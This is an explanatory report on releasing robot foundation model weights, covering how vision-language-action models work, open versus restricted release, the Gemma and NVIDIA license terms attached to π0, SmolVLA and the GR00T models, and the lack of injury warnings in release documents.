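# Open and Restricted Release of Robot Foundation Model Weights: Licenses, Safety Caveats and Misuse

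## What a robot policy checkpoint is and what releasing one involves

A robot foundation model is a neural network that can control robots across many tasks, and often several kinds of robot. Older control software handled one machine doing one job. Most current examples of robot foundation models are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs motor commands. Roboticists use the word policy for any program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next, so a VLA is one kind of robot policy.

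A VLA's weights are the millions or billions of numbers inside the network that store what it learned in training. Developers save these numbers in a file called a checkpoint, and anyone who has the file can run the model and train it further. The startup Physical Intelligence, the model-sharing company Hugging Face and the chipmaker NVIDIA have put robot checkpoints online for anyone to download, while Google DeepMind gives its Gemini Robotics action models only to partners it selects.

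The open releases go back to OpenVLA, which researchers at Stanford, UC Berkeley, the Toyota Research Institute and other institutions published in June 2024. Existing VLAs were largely closed at the time, according to *OpenVLA* (2024). Octo, a small policy, was already public, but its makers had not built it on a pretrained vision-language model. OpenVLA's developers trained it on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of robot recordings. With 7 billion parameters (weights), it beat RT-2-X, an earlier VLA with 55 billion, by 16.5 percentage points in task success across 29 tasks. A later review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), describes reproducibility as a major barrier to VLA research until OpenVLA appeared.

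### From camera image to motor command

Most VLAs, as *ActionCache* (2026) explains, consist of a vision-language backbone with an action module attached. The backbone is a model that someone has already trained on large amounts of images and text. Robot developers borrow it because robot data are scarce: in 2024 even the largest robot datasets held only 100,000 to 1 million examples. Physical Intelligence's π0 is a good model to follow through one cycle, since many later designs resemble it. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe these steps:

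1. Two or three cameras each supply an image, the user supplies an instruction, and the robot reports the angles of its joints.
2. An encoder converts the images into vectors of the same kind that a language model uses for words. The backbone, a 3-billion-parameter open model named PaliGemma, processes images and instruction together.
3. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, combines the backbone's output with the joint angles and produces an action chunk. The chunk holds the next 50 commands, and each command holds a number for every joint and gripper.
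4. The robot carries out the commands in order, at up to 50 per second. After some or all of them the cameras supply new images and the cycle starts again.

The action expert produces its chunk by flow matching. In training, it receives a demonstrated chunk mixed with random noise and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration. In use, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps to reach a chunk the robot can execute.

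Training mixes a demonstrated chunk $A$ with noise $\epsilon$ to give $(1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau A$, where the mixing level $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict $A - \epsilon$. If one demonstrated command is 10 and the random draw is 2, the correct prediction is 8, and a model that works in four steps adds 2 at each step. *ScaleVLA* (2026) uses four steps, and π0 uses ten. Every step reuses the large backbone's output, so the backbone runs only once per chunk and the method stays fast enough for a moving robot.

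OpenVLA instead divides the range of each movement into 256 bins and outputs the bin numbers one after another, much as a language model outputs words. It produces a single action at a time, about six per second on a high-end consumer graphics card. That is slow for tasks like folding a shirt, and OpenVLA did poorly on such tasks when Black and colleagues trained it on their own data. According to *KerColle* (2026), flow matching has since become the dominant design in both company and academic models.

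### From a downloaded file to a moving robot

The download for SmolVLA, a small model that Hugging Face released in June 2025, consists almost entirely of weights. The repository, *smolvla_base*, takes up 915 megabytes, and the weights file accounts for 907 of them, or about two bytes for each of the model's 450 million parameters. Most of the remainder is an animation. The configuration files, a short description and a notebook for fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data) total a few dozen kilobytes.

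Running a checkpoint requires only modest hardware. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) designed SmolVLA to train on a single GPU and to run on consumer GPUs or even a CPU. OpenVLA needs 15 gigabytes of GPU memory to run in its standard form.

The robot can be cheap too. The SO-101 is an open-source hobby arm with six joints, 3D-printed parts and small servo motors. According to Robotics Center's *SO-101 Robot Arm*, it costs $100 to $200 to build, reaches about half a meter and can carry about 500 grams. Most users want a pair, because a person moves the "leader" arm by hand and the "follower" copies it while a computer records. In mid-2026 the motors and electronics for a pair cost $312 in one online shop, according to RCDrone's *SO-ARM101 Robot Arm Servo Motor Kit Pro for LeRobot (Without 3D‑Printed Parts)*. SpecPicks' *AI Robotic Arm Kit with Servo Motors* recorded a price of $360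 for a similar kit on Amazon on May 27. The printed parts, cameras and computer cost extra.

A robot policy also has to fit the robot's body, meaning its joints, grippers and cameras, which roboticists call its embodiment. Black and colleagues trained π0 on seven robot configurations, and the length of a command differs among them. A single UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints, takes seven numbers, while a Franka arm, with seven joints, takes eight. The seventh number might therefore close the gripper on the UR5e but bend a wrist on the Franka. On a robot and task included in π0's training, such as folding a T-shirt, a downloaded base model can work from an instruction alone. On an unfamiliar robot, its training gives no basis for predicting what its commands will do.

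Cameras cause similar trouble. SmolVLA's training data came from 481 datasets that hobbyists and laboratories had shared online with inconsistent camera labels. Shukor and colleagues found that this hurt training, so they sorted the views by hand into top, wrist and side. A user who runs a checkpoint also has to specify the cameras, along with other details of the setup. The sample command in Hugging Face's *π₀ (Pi0) (LeRobot)* requires the type of robot, its port, the resolution and frame rate of each camera, and a sentence that states the task. The page describes the checkpoint as a base model to fine-tune for a specific use.

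To fine-tune a checkpoint, the user needs demonstrations. Shukor and colleagues recorded 50 for each task, ten from each of five starting positions, and then trained only SmolVLA's action expert, leaving the backbone unchanged. Across three tasks on the SO-100, the SO-101's predecessor, SmolVLA scored 78.3%, with partial credit for partly completed tasks. The much larger π0 scored 61.7% after fine-tuning on the same tasks. On the SO-101, SmolVLA scored 90% at putting a Lego brick in a box, but only 50% when the brick started in positions the demonstrations had not covered.

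Harder tasks need more data. Black and colleagues used about 5 hours of recordings for their simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the most complex. Newer models need much less. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples, and that it has run on platforms including the SO-101. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that NVIDIA's GR00T 2 averaged 71% success over 50 tasks with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. With no task-specific demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 at least once in several attempts. That is a low standard for a product, but it means that collecting demonstrations is becoming a smaller obstacle, although the matching robot body and cameras are still necessary.

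The last link is the low-level controller, the conventional software and electronics that carry out the policy's commands. On the SO-101, the policy outputs target positions, and the servos turn until they reach them. More expensive arms can regulate the force at each joint and give way on contact. A low-level controller may also cap speed, force and range of motion, whatever the policy commands. The controller is part of the robot and is not included in the checkpoint.

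SmolVLA's timing shows how much depends on that controller. In the real-world tests, the robot executed all 50 commands in a chunk before the model received a new image, which takes about 1.7 seconds at 30 commands per second. If a hand enters the workspace during that time, the policy cannot react, and any response has to come from the low-level controller, a separate sensor or a person at the power switch. Shukor and colleagues also built a version that requests the next chunk before the current one runs out, which shortens the gap.

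### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with hosted access, access through a programming interface and downloadable weights in between. Solaiman had text and image generators in mind. For robot models, it helps to divide the downloadable-weights category further by who may download the weights and on what terms.

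If a developer keeps a model fully closed, outsiders may see a paper or a video of the robot at work, but they cannot run the model.

With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send inputs and receive outputs. Google offers Gemini Robotics ER 2 this way. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes it as a reasoning model that watches the scene, plans the steps of a task, and hands the movements to a separate VLA. Developers can also host an action model. SmolVLA's software lets a robot send its observations to a remote server and receive action chunks. But a robot has to keep moving when the network is slow or absent, so Google also makes a VLA that runs on the robot itself.

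A developer can also give a model to selected testers. Early-access partners can run Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 on their own machines, but the public cannot download it. Similarly, three launch partners were running Praxis-1, a robot model from the video-generation company Runway, on a humanoid, an industrial arm and a warehouse robot before Runway opened it to everyone in November 2026.

Once anyone may download the weights, what they may do with them depends on the license. A restrictive license forbids certain uses, most often commercial ones. NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T N1.7* presents permission for commercial production as new in that version and as removing a barrier for companies that had been testing GR00T models in research or prototypes. A permissive license such as Apache 2.0 allows any use with few conditions. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) announced the model's weights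 under Apache 2.0, along with code for running and fine-tuning it.

The fullest kind of release adds the training data and training code. SmolVLA came with both. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes a VLA whose developers used only published datasets and provided the code for both training stages so that others could repeat the work. They still built the model on an existing backbone, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B.

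A developer can release more than a model's weights and still not use a standard open license. In March 2025, NVIDIA published training data and simulation benchmarks along with GR00T N1 (*GR00T N1*, 2025), but it released the model under its own license terms.

### Open weights and open source

Open weights are weights that anyone may download, whatever the license permits. Companies often call such models open source, but that is a stricter standard. It comes from ordinary software, where it requires the source code, the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. AI systems had no agreed equivalent, according to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, in which the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the software standard, tried to supply one in 2024. Under that definition, a model is open source if people are free to use, study, share and modify it.

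Open weights can fall short of this standard because of their license. Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA in 2023, for example, but its terms prohibited commercial reuse, according to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open weight AI*. Open weights can also fall short because the training data and code are missing. Without these, a user can run and fine-tune the weights but cannot fully inspect or reproduce the model, as Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI* explains.

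How much of the data a developer must publish is still in dispute. Under the 2024 definition, a developer who cannot share the data may publish a detailed description instead. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* reports the objection that a model without freely available data is not open source. *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), on the security blog Schneier on Security, argues that a neural network's training data is its source code.

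Public datasets made up only 9.1% of π0's training mixture, and the rest came from Physical Intelligence's own recordings. Someone with the weights can adapt π0 to a new arm but would need those recordings to repeat its training. OpenVLA's developers released their data and code, but they built on Llama 2 and two image encoders whose makers had published weights without training data. An outsider can therefore reproduce OpenVLA only by starting from those published weights.

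The table lists the main releases by date. Two of the newest, Praxis-1 and GR00T 2, are world action models, which predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. The entry for Xiaomi's model follows the company's announcement in TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). NVIDIA listed GR00T 2 among its open models again on December 1, 2026. On November 10, Google DeepMind announced a newer VLA, which Parada (2026) presents as its most capable in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

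| Date | Model and developer | Degree of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenVLA (Stanford, UC Berkeley and others) | Weights, training data and code | *OpenVLA* |
| October 2024 | π0 (Physical Intelligence) | Paper first; weights public by June 2025, permissive license | Black and colleagues; Shukor and colleagues |
| March 2025 | GR00T N1 (NVIDIA) | Weights and training data, company terms | *GR00T N1* |
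| June 2025 | SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | Weights, training data and code, permissive license | Shukor and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 (Google DeepMind) | Hosted access | Hansen and Xu |
| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2 (Google DeepMind) | Early-access partners | Parada |
| August 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (Xiaomi) | Announced as open source | TechNode |
| November 2026 | GR00T 2 (NVIDIA) | Announced as an open model | Docca; NVIDIA |
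| November 2026 | Praxis-1 (Runway) | Weights and code, permissive license | Runway |

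## Permissive release: π0 from Physical Intelligence and SmolVLA from Hugging Face

Physical Intelligence published the weights of π0 on February 4, 2025, about three months after the paper. The weights came with openpi, a code repository for running and fine-tuning the model. Physical Intelligence (2025) also supplied versions fine-tuned for two robot setups common in research laboratories: ALOHA, a low-cost system with two arms, and DROID, which pairs a single Franka arm with a public dataset. On the same day, Hugging Face released a version of π0 converted for its own robotics software, LeRobot. By the following evening, the openpi repository had 937 stars (bookmarks from users) and 57 copies, according to the code registry Ecosyste.ms.

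SmolVLA followed in June. Both developers wanted people outside the large companies to use their models, and both gave their reasons in writing.

### The developers' case for openness

Physical Intelligence expects general-purpose models that can control any robot to become the normal way to control robots. In its February 2025 post, the company says that much is still unknown about how to build such models and how people will use them, and that the robotics community will have to work together to find out. It says open releases of language and vision-language models led to a "Cambrian explosion" of applications and research methods. It hopes openpi will do the same for robotics and encourage people to share larger datasets.

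The release also served the company's own research. Physical Intelligence had developed π0 on its own robots and did not know how well it would transfer to others. It asked everyone who tried the model for feedback, which it said could guide its future work, and invited partners to discuss customized versions. Before the launch, collaborators had run openpi at the University of Montreal, the University of Washington, KAIST and elsewhere, in rooms that were not in the training data. These were more tests than one company could easily arrange by itself.

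The post contains no figures for the comparison with language models. SmolVLA is better evidence, because its developers, Shukor and colleagues, did what Physical Intelligence had hoped others would do. Within four months of the release, they had fine-tuned π0 on their own cheap arms and found that their much smaller model scored higher. They could not have run that test if Physical Intelligence had not released the weights. The two models scored nearly the same on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, with 87.3% for SmolVLA and 86.0% for π0.

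Shukor and colleagues also ask for more openness than Physical Intelligence provided. They complain that many developers share only weights and withhold training details and essential parts of their methods. They argue that reaching human-level ability in robotics will take a stronger commitment to open source. They also count cost as a barrier, since OpenVLA was open but needed a lot of computing power and expensive robots. SmolVLA trains about 40% faster than π0 and uses a sixth of the memory.

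They also argue that hobbyists and laboratories with cheap, standardized arms can record demonstrations wherever they are and upload them, which produces a more varied collection than one laboratory would make. The 481 shared datasets behind SmolVLA hold about 22,900 demonstrations. Many had poor labels, such as "Hold", "Up" or placeholder text, so the team had a vision-language model write new ones. The data still raised SmolVLA's average on the three real-world tasks from 51.7% to 78.3%. Stacking cubes rose from 40% to 90% and sorting them from 35% to 70%, but picking up a cube and placing it in a box fell from 80% to 75%.

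This comparison supports open data more directly than open weights. A company could collect volunteers' recordings and keep the resulting model private, although volunteers might then have less reason to contribute.

### What Physical Intelligence released and what it kept

The openpi repository now holds three base models: π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. Physical Intelligence's *openpi* describes all three as pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, which few outsiders could collect. π0-FAST outputs actions as a sequence of tokens, as OpenVLA does. It follows instructions somewhat better than π0 but takes four to five times as much compute to run. The company added π0.5 in September 2025 as an upgrade that works better in unfamiliar surroundings.

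The release also includes versions of the base models for particular jobs, such as folding towels, unpacking food from a plastic container and taking the cap off a pen. The DROID versions are the most general. Physical Intelligence describes them as the first models to follow instructions successfully on DROID robots in entirely new environments.

Running a model takes a graphics card with more than 8 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights takes 22.5 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming card. Full fine-tuning takes more than 70 gigabytes and requires a data center card. In the company's own experiments, 1 to 20 hours of recordings were enough to teach π0 a variety of tasks.

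Most of the recordings used to train π0 remain private, but in June 2025 Physical Intelligence published instructions for training a model on the full DROID dataset, which is public. The instructions approximate how the company trained its own DROID version of π0-FAST, so outsiders can roughly repeat that last stage of training but cannot reproduce the base model.

The public release of π0.5 also omits parts of the system described in the π0.5 paper. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)* lists three components that Physical Intelligence did not release: subtask prediction, action tokenization and reinforcement learning. Subtask prediction breaks a long chore, such as cleaning a kitchen, into short steps. A user who downloads π0.5 gets the part that turns an instruction into movement, but has to supply the steps some other way.

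Physical Intelligence has since announced π0.6 and π0.7 but, based on indirect evidence, appears not to have released weights for either. In April 2026 The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles, treated the release of π0.7's weights as an open question. On August 27 the model directory LLM Reference listed only π0 and π0.5 for the company. *OpenPIE-0.6*, from the outside group exla-ai, describes its version of π0.6 as the first fully open-source implementation, a claim that would make little sense if official weights were available.

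Without the weights, outsiders cannot check the newer results. The Machine Herald reports that in one demonstration, π0.7 succeeded at operating an unfamiliar air fryer 5% of the time at first, and 95% of the time after a person had spent about half an hour rewording the instructions. Another laboratory would need the weights to find out how much of that gain came from the model and how much from the person.

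The 2025 post included no promise of further releases and no rule for when to stop them. Its argument about shared effort would apply to π0.7 as much as it did to π0.

### Two licenses for one model

The openpi code is licensed under Apache 2.0. Licensing for the weights is more complicated because π0's backbone, PaliGemma, is a Gemma model that Google released with conditions.

Neither the announcement nor the repository's front page mentions a license. Ecosyste.ms lists only Apache 2.0 for openpi. The fullest account of the license files comes from an unofficial copy of the weights, *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint*. Its maintainer says Physical Intelligence distributes openpi with two licenses, Apache 2.0 and the Gemma Terms of Use, and includes both with the copy.

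Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (April 1, 2026 version) apply to the original models and to "Model Derivatives," which Google defines to include modified versions of Gemma and works based on it. π0 seems to fit both descriptions, since about nine-tenths of the model consists of PaliGemma's weights, altered by further training. A copy of π0 that a user has fine-tuned to fold towels would fit them too.

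Anyone who passes a derivative on must pass on Google's conditions with it. Suppose a company fine-tunes π0 for a warehouse arm and sells the arm with the weights inside. It then has to:

1. write Google's use restrictions into its contract with the buyer as an enforceable provision, and notify the buyer that they apply;
2. give the buyer a copy of the terms;
3. mark the files it has modified;
4. include a text file stating that Gemma is subject to the terms.

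A buyer who resells the arm has the same duties toward the next owner. The company would still have these duties if it kept the weights on a server and sent commands to the arm, because Google counts hosted access as distribution and waives only the requirement to include the text file. If the company uses the arm only in its own warehouse, it doesn't have to pass on the restrictions but must still obey them. The requirement to pass them on predates π0 and appears in the April 2024 version of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*.

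Google may end the agreement with anyone who breaks it, and that person must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. A robotics company could therefore lose a policy it had trained on its own recordings, if Google discovered the breach and could enforce the terms.

### Rules written for text

The restrictions forbid users from breaking the law with the model and require them to follow Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. The February 2024 version of that policy, which predates the π0 paper by eight months, deals mostly with generated content: spam, malware, defamation, hateful or sexual material, and instructions for making illegal substances. It does not mention robots, weapons or military use.

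A few entries do apply to robots. Google forbids users to "perform or facilitate dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities", which covers hitting someone with a robot arm. It also forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, which would be easy to do with a mobile robot that has cameras. Another entry covers automated decisions that affect people's well-being, including in healthcare, though Google placed it in a list about misleading content.

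Deliberate attacks are illegal, so the ban on unlawful use already covers them. It is less clear whether the policy covers carelessness, such as testing a newly fine-tuned checkpoint on a strong industrial arm while a colleague stands within reach. That may well be a dangerous activity, but Google's examples concern crime, unlicensed professional work, disruption of services, evasion of safety filters and harmful content. None of them concerns speed, force, distance from people or an emergency stop, so the policy doesn't help a user who wants to comply run the arm safely.

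Google has since released Gemma 4 under a simpler license, Apache 2.0, which the company recommends for its "well-understood terms" on modification and reuse (*Gemma 4*, 2026). A robot model built on Gemma 4 would therefore inherit no list of prohibited uses. π0 and π0.5 keep the older conditions because they contain an older Gemma model.

### Conflicting labels

People who download these models from Hugging Face may never learn of Google's conditions, because some pages label the models Apache 2.0. Hugging Face's *pi0*, the page for its first port of π0, carried that label in 2025. *Model Card for pi0*, which describes a π0 policy uploaded by Hugging Face staff member pepijn223, has the same label. A copy of the LeRobot documentation also lists π0's license as Apache 2.0 and describes this as consistent with openpi.

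Hugging Face changed the license label for π0.5 to "gemma" in the edit *add license and language tag*, but the text of the same model card still states that the model follows openpi's license. A later Hugging Face page, *PI0.5 v2 initialization checkpoint*, states more clearly that π0.5 derives from PaliGemma and that the Gemma license applies. However, a copy of the LeRobot documentation on Mintlify gives Apache 2.0 for π0.5 as well.

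Both models contain PaliGemma, so there is no obvious reason for them to have different licenses. Most likely, Physical Intelligence put its own code and contributions under Apache 2.0, and Google's terms still cover the weights. Physical Intelligence cannot waive Google's terms, so a cautious user would follow both licenses.

The confusion spreads as people build on the models. At one count, users had published 328 fine-tuned versions of Hugging Face's π0.5 port and 49 of its newer π0 port. Each publisher has to choose a label, and a wrong label misleads anyone who downloads that version.

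SmolVLA avoids the Gemma terms because its backbone, SmolVLM-2, comes from Hugging Face itself. However, SmolVLA's own license is hard to find. In autumn 2025, the Hugging Face page hosting the base weights had no license label or license file. In *Open source License info*, a user named hongjianfan, who wanted to fine-tune the model for a conference demonstration, asked for a license after finding none on the model card. *SmolVLA (LeRobot)*, by yrrhall, copies the text of a newer card, which gives fine-tuning for a specific use case as the intended use but also names no license.

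Hugging Face probably means SmolVLA to be under Apache 2.0, although the license is missing. araycn's *Model Card for smolvla* lists that license for a version the user fine-tuned and uploaded with LeRobot. Shukor and colleagues call the model open source and released the code, the training data and the design of the robot arm along with it, so the missing license looks like an oversight. It could still stop a careful company from using the model, because putting a file online does not by itself give other people permission to build products on it.

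### Warnings about performance, not injury

The release documents contain many warnings, nearly all about whether the robot will complete its task. Physical Intelligence calls the release an experiment and does not expect every attempt to adapt π0 to succeed. "π0 may or may not work for you", the company writes in its post. It also cautions that the ALOHA versions may be very sensitive to how a user has set up the robot.

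The caveat appears again on the openpi front page, along with a note that one DROID version may follow instructions less well than another. The only passage there headed "WARNING" concerns an installation step that permanently changes files in a software cache. Hugging Face's *π0 and π0-FAST* (2025) warns that the converted model performs worse than the original and recommends fine-tuning. The limitations that Shukor and colleagues list for SmolVLA include its small dataset, its training data from a single type of robot and its restriction to short, simple tasks, but not injury.

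None of this includes instructions to keep people out of the robot's reach, have an emergency stop, limit speed or force, or make the first runs slowly. It also doesn't include a request not to use the models to hurt anyone. The closest thing to a safety measure in openpi is a script that runs the model on random input with no robot attached, which Physical Intelligence offers for testing the software. The only rules against misuse that apply to π0's users are in Google's terms. Those terms also contain the most direct statement about risk, a disclaimer that users "assume any and all risks" of using or distributing the model.

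Warning that a robot model "may or may not work" leaves out the more serious kind of failure, in which the robot injures someone. A language model that fails usually produces a bad paragraph, but when π0 fails on an unfamiliar robot, it still sends commands and the robot carries them out. A towel might stay unfolded, or the arm might swing into the person holding the towel. An experienced roboticist would know this without being told, but Physical Intelligence wrote that it wanted "anyone" to be able to experiment, and SmolVLA's developers drew on recordings from people's homes and hope to bring in more newcomers.

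Neither developer answers this objection in the release documents, though one can piece together a defense from them. Both present their base models as starting points for fine-tuning on the user's own robot, which the user knows and the developer does not. Limits on force and speed belong in the low-level controller, and the right limits differ greatly from one arm to another. Although Shukor and colleagues describe the Franka arm as designed for safe manipulation, it is much stronger than the SO-101, so the same limits would not suit both.

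That explains why the developers published no numbers, but not why they published no warning. Physical Intelligence could not predict how well π0 would perform on other people's robots either, and it warned about that several times. Advice to stand clear and keep a hand near the power switch would suit any arm, though it matters little for a hobby arm on a desk and much more for an industrial arm like the UR5e. Some users would ignore the advice, but the developers could give it in one sentence.

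## Release under company terms: NVIDIA's GR00T models

NVIDIA lets anyone download the weights of its GR00T robot models, but it writes its own licenses for them. GR00T N1, released in March 2025, was licensed for research and evaluation only. In April 2026 NVIDIA began allowing commercial use, and it has since released at least one GR00T model under a newer license with no conditions about guardrails or ethics.

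### Why NVIDIA gives robot models away

In a post about its work with Hugging Face, NVIDIA argues that the cost of the large datasets, simulators and computing power needed to train robot models holds robotics back. Like Physical Intelligence, it expects sharing to speed the field up. NVIDIA can supply resources that few others can. For the launch of GR00T N1, it produced 780,000 simulated demonstrations in 11 hours, the equivalent of 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. Adding them to real recordings improved the model's performance by 40%.

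Open weights also give users more control. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, points out that organizations can adapt open models with their own data and run them on infrastructure they control. A manufacturer could fine-tune GR00T on recordings of its production line without sending the recordings to anyone else. Catanzaro, in *NVIDIA Launches Open Models and Data to Accelerate AI Innovation*, also writes that open technologies broaden access to AI and fuel American innovation. In December 2026, NVIDIA said the aim of a group of open models that included GR00T 2 was US technology leadership.

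NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in releasing GR00T, because it sells the hardware. The GR00T model cards list only NVIDIA chips as supported. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design at GTC* (Rojas, 2026) says the latest additions to Isaac, the robotics platform that includes GR00T, are meant to bring more industrial robot makers onto a single software stack. A robot maker that adopts GR00T will probably buy NVIDIA processors to train it and another for each robot it sells.

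All these reasons would support a standard permissive license equally well. The best case for company terms is that they let a developer publish weights earlier than it otherwise would. NVIDIA could give N1 to researchers while the model was still immature, keep competitors from selling products based on it, and relax the terms later.

### Research only, from N1 to N1.6

Under the N1 license, users could run, modify and share the model, but only for research or evaluation. Anyone who published a modified version had to keep that limit on it. NVIDIA exempted itself and its affiliates from the limit, even for versions modified by others. If a university fine-tuned N1 to sort machine parts and published the result, a parts supplier could test that model but not use it in production, although NVIDIA apparently could.

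The license contained no rule about dangerous uses, and its limit on commercial use protected NVIDIA's commercial position but did little for bystanders. The terms allowed a laboratory to run N1 on a strong industrial arm with people standing next to it, but barred a warehouse from using N1 at all, even if it had fenced off its robot and tested it for months.

The license on the weights also confused people, because NVIDIA had released the code under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. A developer fine-tuning GR00T for industrial robots asked on NVIDIA's forum whether the weights could be used in a product (*Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*). The model card added to the confusion by listing startups and companies among the intended users.

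NVIDIA added to the confusion with N1.5, whose model card first described it as ready for "commercial/non-commercial use". In *Update README.md*, youliangt changed this to "non-commercial use", the wording that now appears in NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.5-3B*. The terms had not changed, since the card already linked to a license whose file name included "Noncommercial" and a date in March 2022, three years before N1. But anyone who relied on the first version could have started building a product they had no right to sell. NVIDIA kept the research-or-evaluation limit for N1.6.

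### Which license applies to N1.7

NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7 in early access on April 17, 2026. NVIDIA (2026) called the model "factory-floor ready" and said its commercial license allowed production use from that day in material handling, packaging and inspection. However, NVIDIA's GR00T product page describes early access as a chance to experiment, build prototypes and do research "ahead of the full commercial release". Companies therefore had permission to use the model in factories before that release.

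NVIDIA has named three different licenses for models in the N1.7 family:

- On the base model's card, which survives in a user's copy, NVIDIA states that it released the model under the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement.
- In a tutorial on its developer blog, NVIDIA states that it released the model under Apache 2.0.
- For a version fine-tuned to move apples, published on July 1, NVIDIA (2026) names a newer document, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement.

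hrayo712, in *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, noticed that GitHub and the model card disagreed and asked NVIDIA to clarify. The likeliest explanation is that Apache 2.0 covers only the code. NVIDIA splits its licensing this way for GR00T-WholeBodyControl, a related project that keeps humanoids balanced: NVIDIA's *License* puts the source code under Apache 2.0 and the weights under the Open Model License. The tutorial, however, applies Apache 2.0 to the model itself.

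Until NVIDIA clarifies which license covers the base weights, a cautious company should assume it is the Open Model License, the strictest of the three. NVIDIA made the apple model by training N1.7 on 402 demonstrations. A company that did the same with its own recordings would have a very similar model under stricter terms, because only NVIDIA can choose a new license for its weights.

The next model may come under yet another license. On November 9, NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, which appears to be the model it had previewed as GR00T N2 for the end of 2026. 易 (2026) reported in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that NVIDIA planned to release the weights, code and adaptation recipes in December. Maldonado (2026) noted in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* on November 18 that the company had not yet named a license.

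NVIDIA will probably release GR00T 2 under OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation license written for AI models. It plans to use that license for future GR00T releases, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Releases OpenMDW-1.1, NVIDIA Announces Broad AI Model Family Adoption*. Build Fast with AI reports that the license already covers Cosmos 3, which belongs to the model family NVIDIA used to build GR00T 2. If GR00T 2 is released under the same license, NVIDIA will have stopped writing its own terms for its main robot model.

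### The Open Model License and the Open Model Agreement

The two documents have similar names and openings, and both allow commercial use, but they differ in how much control NVIDIA keeps after a user downloads the model. The table compares the October 2025 version of the license (NVIDIA, 2025) with the April 2026 agreement (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Subject | Open Model License (October 2025) | Open Model Agreement (April 2026) |
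|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed |
| Duration | Perpetual, but revocable on stated grounds | Perpetual and irrevocable, except after certain lawsuits |
| Removing a guardrail | Ends the user's rights unless the user substitutes a similar one | No condition |
| Trustworthy AI terms | User must comply | No condition |
| Later changes | NVIDIA may update the terms to meet legal requirements; users must accept or stop | No such clause |
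| Models for narrow tasks | NVIDIA may label a model "Special-Purpose" | No such category |
| Credit | License notice; in some cases "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" | Existing notices only |
| Patent or copyright suits over the model | End the user's license | End the user's license |
| Claims by third parties | User indemnifies NVIDIA | User indemnifies NVIDIA |
| Export and sanctions law | User must comply | User must comply |

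The clause on later changes could be expensive for a robot maker. If NVIDIA updated the license to meet a new regulation, a company with a thousand robots in the field would have to accept the new terms or stop using the model and everything derived from it. Users of NVIDIA's language models also disliked this clause. When NVIDIA changed the license of one of its Nemotron models, \_\_JockY\_\_, in *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, welcomed the end of the "rug-pull clauses" and of the restrictions on guardrails. The Open Model Agreement opens with almost the same words as the Nemotron license NVIDIA (2025) issued in December, so NVIDIA seems to have adopted the looser terms for its language models first and then for its robot models.

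The Open Model License incorporates the Trustworthy AI terms in a single sentence under the heading "AI Ethics". The terms themselves are on a separate page of NVIDIA's website, so a user has to follow a link to learn what they require. The software license that NVIDIA (2026) issued in May still requires customers to comply with them. For a model under the Open Model Agreement, however, almost the only remaining limits on use are export and sanctions laws, which would apply anyway.

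Both newer documents include an indemnity, which the N1 license did not. If a company fine-tunes N1.7 for a packing robot, and the robot breaks a visitor's wrist and the visitor sues NVIDIA, the company must cover NVIDIA's costs under either document. In the N1 license, NVIDIA disclaimed liability to the user but did not require the user to pay for other people's claims. NVIDIA therefore shifted more of the financial risk to users when it opened GR00T to commercial use.

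### What a guardrail could be in a robot policy

NVIDIA did not write the guardrail condition specifically for robots. The June 2024 version of its Open Model License (NVIDIA, 2024) did not include one among its conditions for use. By April 2025, NVIDIA had added a strict version, under which users who disabled or weakened a guardrail lost the license even if they installed a replacement. The same wording appears in the general community license that NVIDIA (2025) published that month. By October, NVIDIA had added the exception for a similar replacement.

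The condition covers "any technical limitation, safety guardrail or associated safety guardrail hyperparameter", and security and authentication mechanisms, if the model contains them. In a language model, a guardrail is usually training that makes the model refuse certain requests, or a filter that blocks certain answers. N1.7 outputs numbers for a robot's motors, and its card doesn't describe any refusal training or filter.

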